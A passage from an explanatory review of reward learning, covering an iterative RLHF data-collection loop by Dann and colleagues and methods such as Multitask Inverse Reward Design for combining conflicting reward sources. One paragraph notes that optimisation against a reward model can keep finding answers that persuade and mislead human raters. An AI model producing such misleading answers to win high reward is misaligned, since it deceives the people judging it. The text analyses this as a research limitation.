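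In five simulated control tasks, this reduced the prediction error in regions with abrupt dynamics, such as contact with the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. In one task, the average error over all states rose, because the simulator became more accurate in the difficult regions and less accurate elsewhere. In a separate test on four tasks, agents trained only in the improved simulator came close to the best possible real return. Agents trained in a simulator learned from ordinary reward-seeking behaviour failed in three of the four.

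Dann and colleagues propose the same loop for RLHF. The developer trains a reward model, optimises a policy against it, shows people the policy's answers, adds their judgements to the data and repeats. In the four-action example, the first optimised policy always takes D. If people then compare D with C ten times, they choose C about 98% of the time, and D's score falls below C's. Ten comparisons between actions drawn from the base policy would probably not include D.

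Their experiments don't test this version, and the analogy is incomplete. A developer can measure a simulator's error wherever they can collect real transitions, but can detect a reward model's error only through human judgement. If people find D persuasive, every round confirms its score, and optimisation keeps finding answers that mislead them. The loop also shows people only answers that the reward model scores highly, so it can correct overestimates but may never show them a good answer with a low score. A language model may have many unrelated faults, and if correcting one doesn't help with the others, each needs its own round.

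Dann and colleagues prove that a regularised version of the data-collection game converges, but their bound on the final error assumes that the collected data cover every policy of interest. The active sampling was supposed to achieve that coverage.

### Sources that conflict

Different kinds of feedback can point to different rewards. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. She may be trying to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in at weak moments. If one method learns her reward from what she says and another learns it from what she chooses, at least one of them is confidently wrong.

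Bayes' rule handles conflicting sources badly. Suppose one source estimates that Alice values toast 3 more than cake, the other estimates 3 less, and each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying the likelihoods gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.35. This implies near certainty that Alice is indifferent, even though each source's estimate is six of its own standard deviations away from indifference.

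If the uncertainty sets from two sources have no reward function in common, the developer can at least tell that one of the bounds is false. The developer can then use the union of the sets, which contains the true reward if either source is right. For example, the difference in reward between toast and cake might be between 2 and 4 according to one source and between −4 and −2 according to the other. Choosing by a fair coin then has a worst-case regret of 2, and no other way of choosing has a lower one.

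Krasheninnikov and colleagues want a distribution over rewards that also lets an agent keep its options open and ask useful questions. The right reward sometimes lies between those the sources suggest. If one source gives most weight to a flight's price and the other to its duration, the distribution should include compromises under which a flight of medium price and duration is best.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines the two reward functions through the behaviour they produce instead of averaging them. It picks a random proportion, simulates trajectories from agents that optimise each reward, mixes them in that proportion, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward that explains the mixture. Repeating this produces a distribution over rewards. If the true reward is linear in the known features, optimising any reward in the distribution gives at least as much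 true return as optimising the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee requires no bound on either source's error, but it gives no protection if both sources are badly wrong.

The choice of distribution also depends on how far to trust agreement between the sources. In a simulated kitchen, one source values cake at 3 and toast at 0, the other does the reverse, and both value pasta at 1. Optimising either reward produces cake or toast, never pasta. An agent that trusts this agreement should turn the flour into dough, which both cake and toast need. But each source may be wrong about the dish it values most, in which case pasta would be best and the agent should leave the flour alone. An agent using MIRD makes the dough, while one using a variant that lets each feature's value come from either source keeps the flour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods only in this small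 kitchen, where the agent knows the effects of every action, and they leave open how well the distributions would help an agent decide what to ask Alice.
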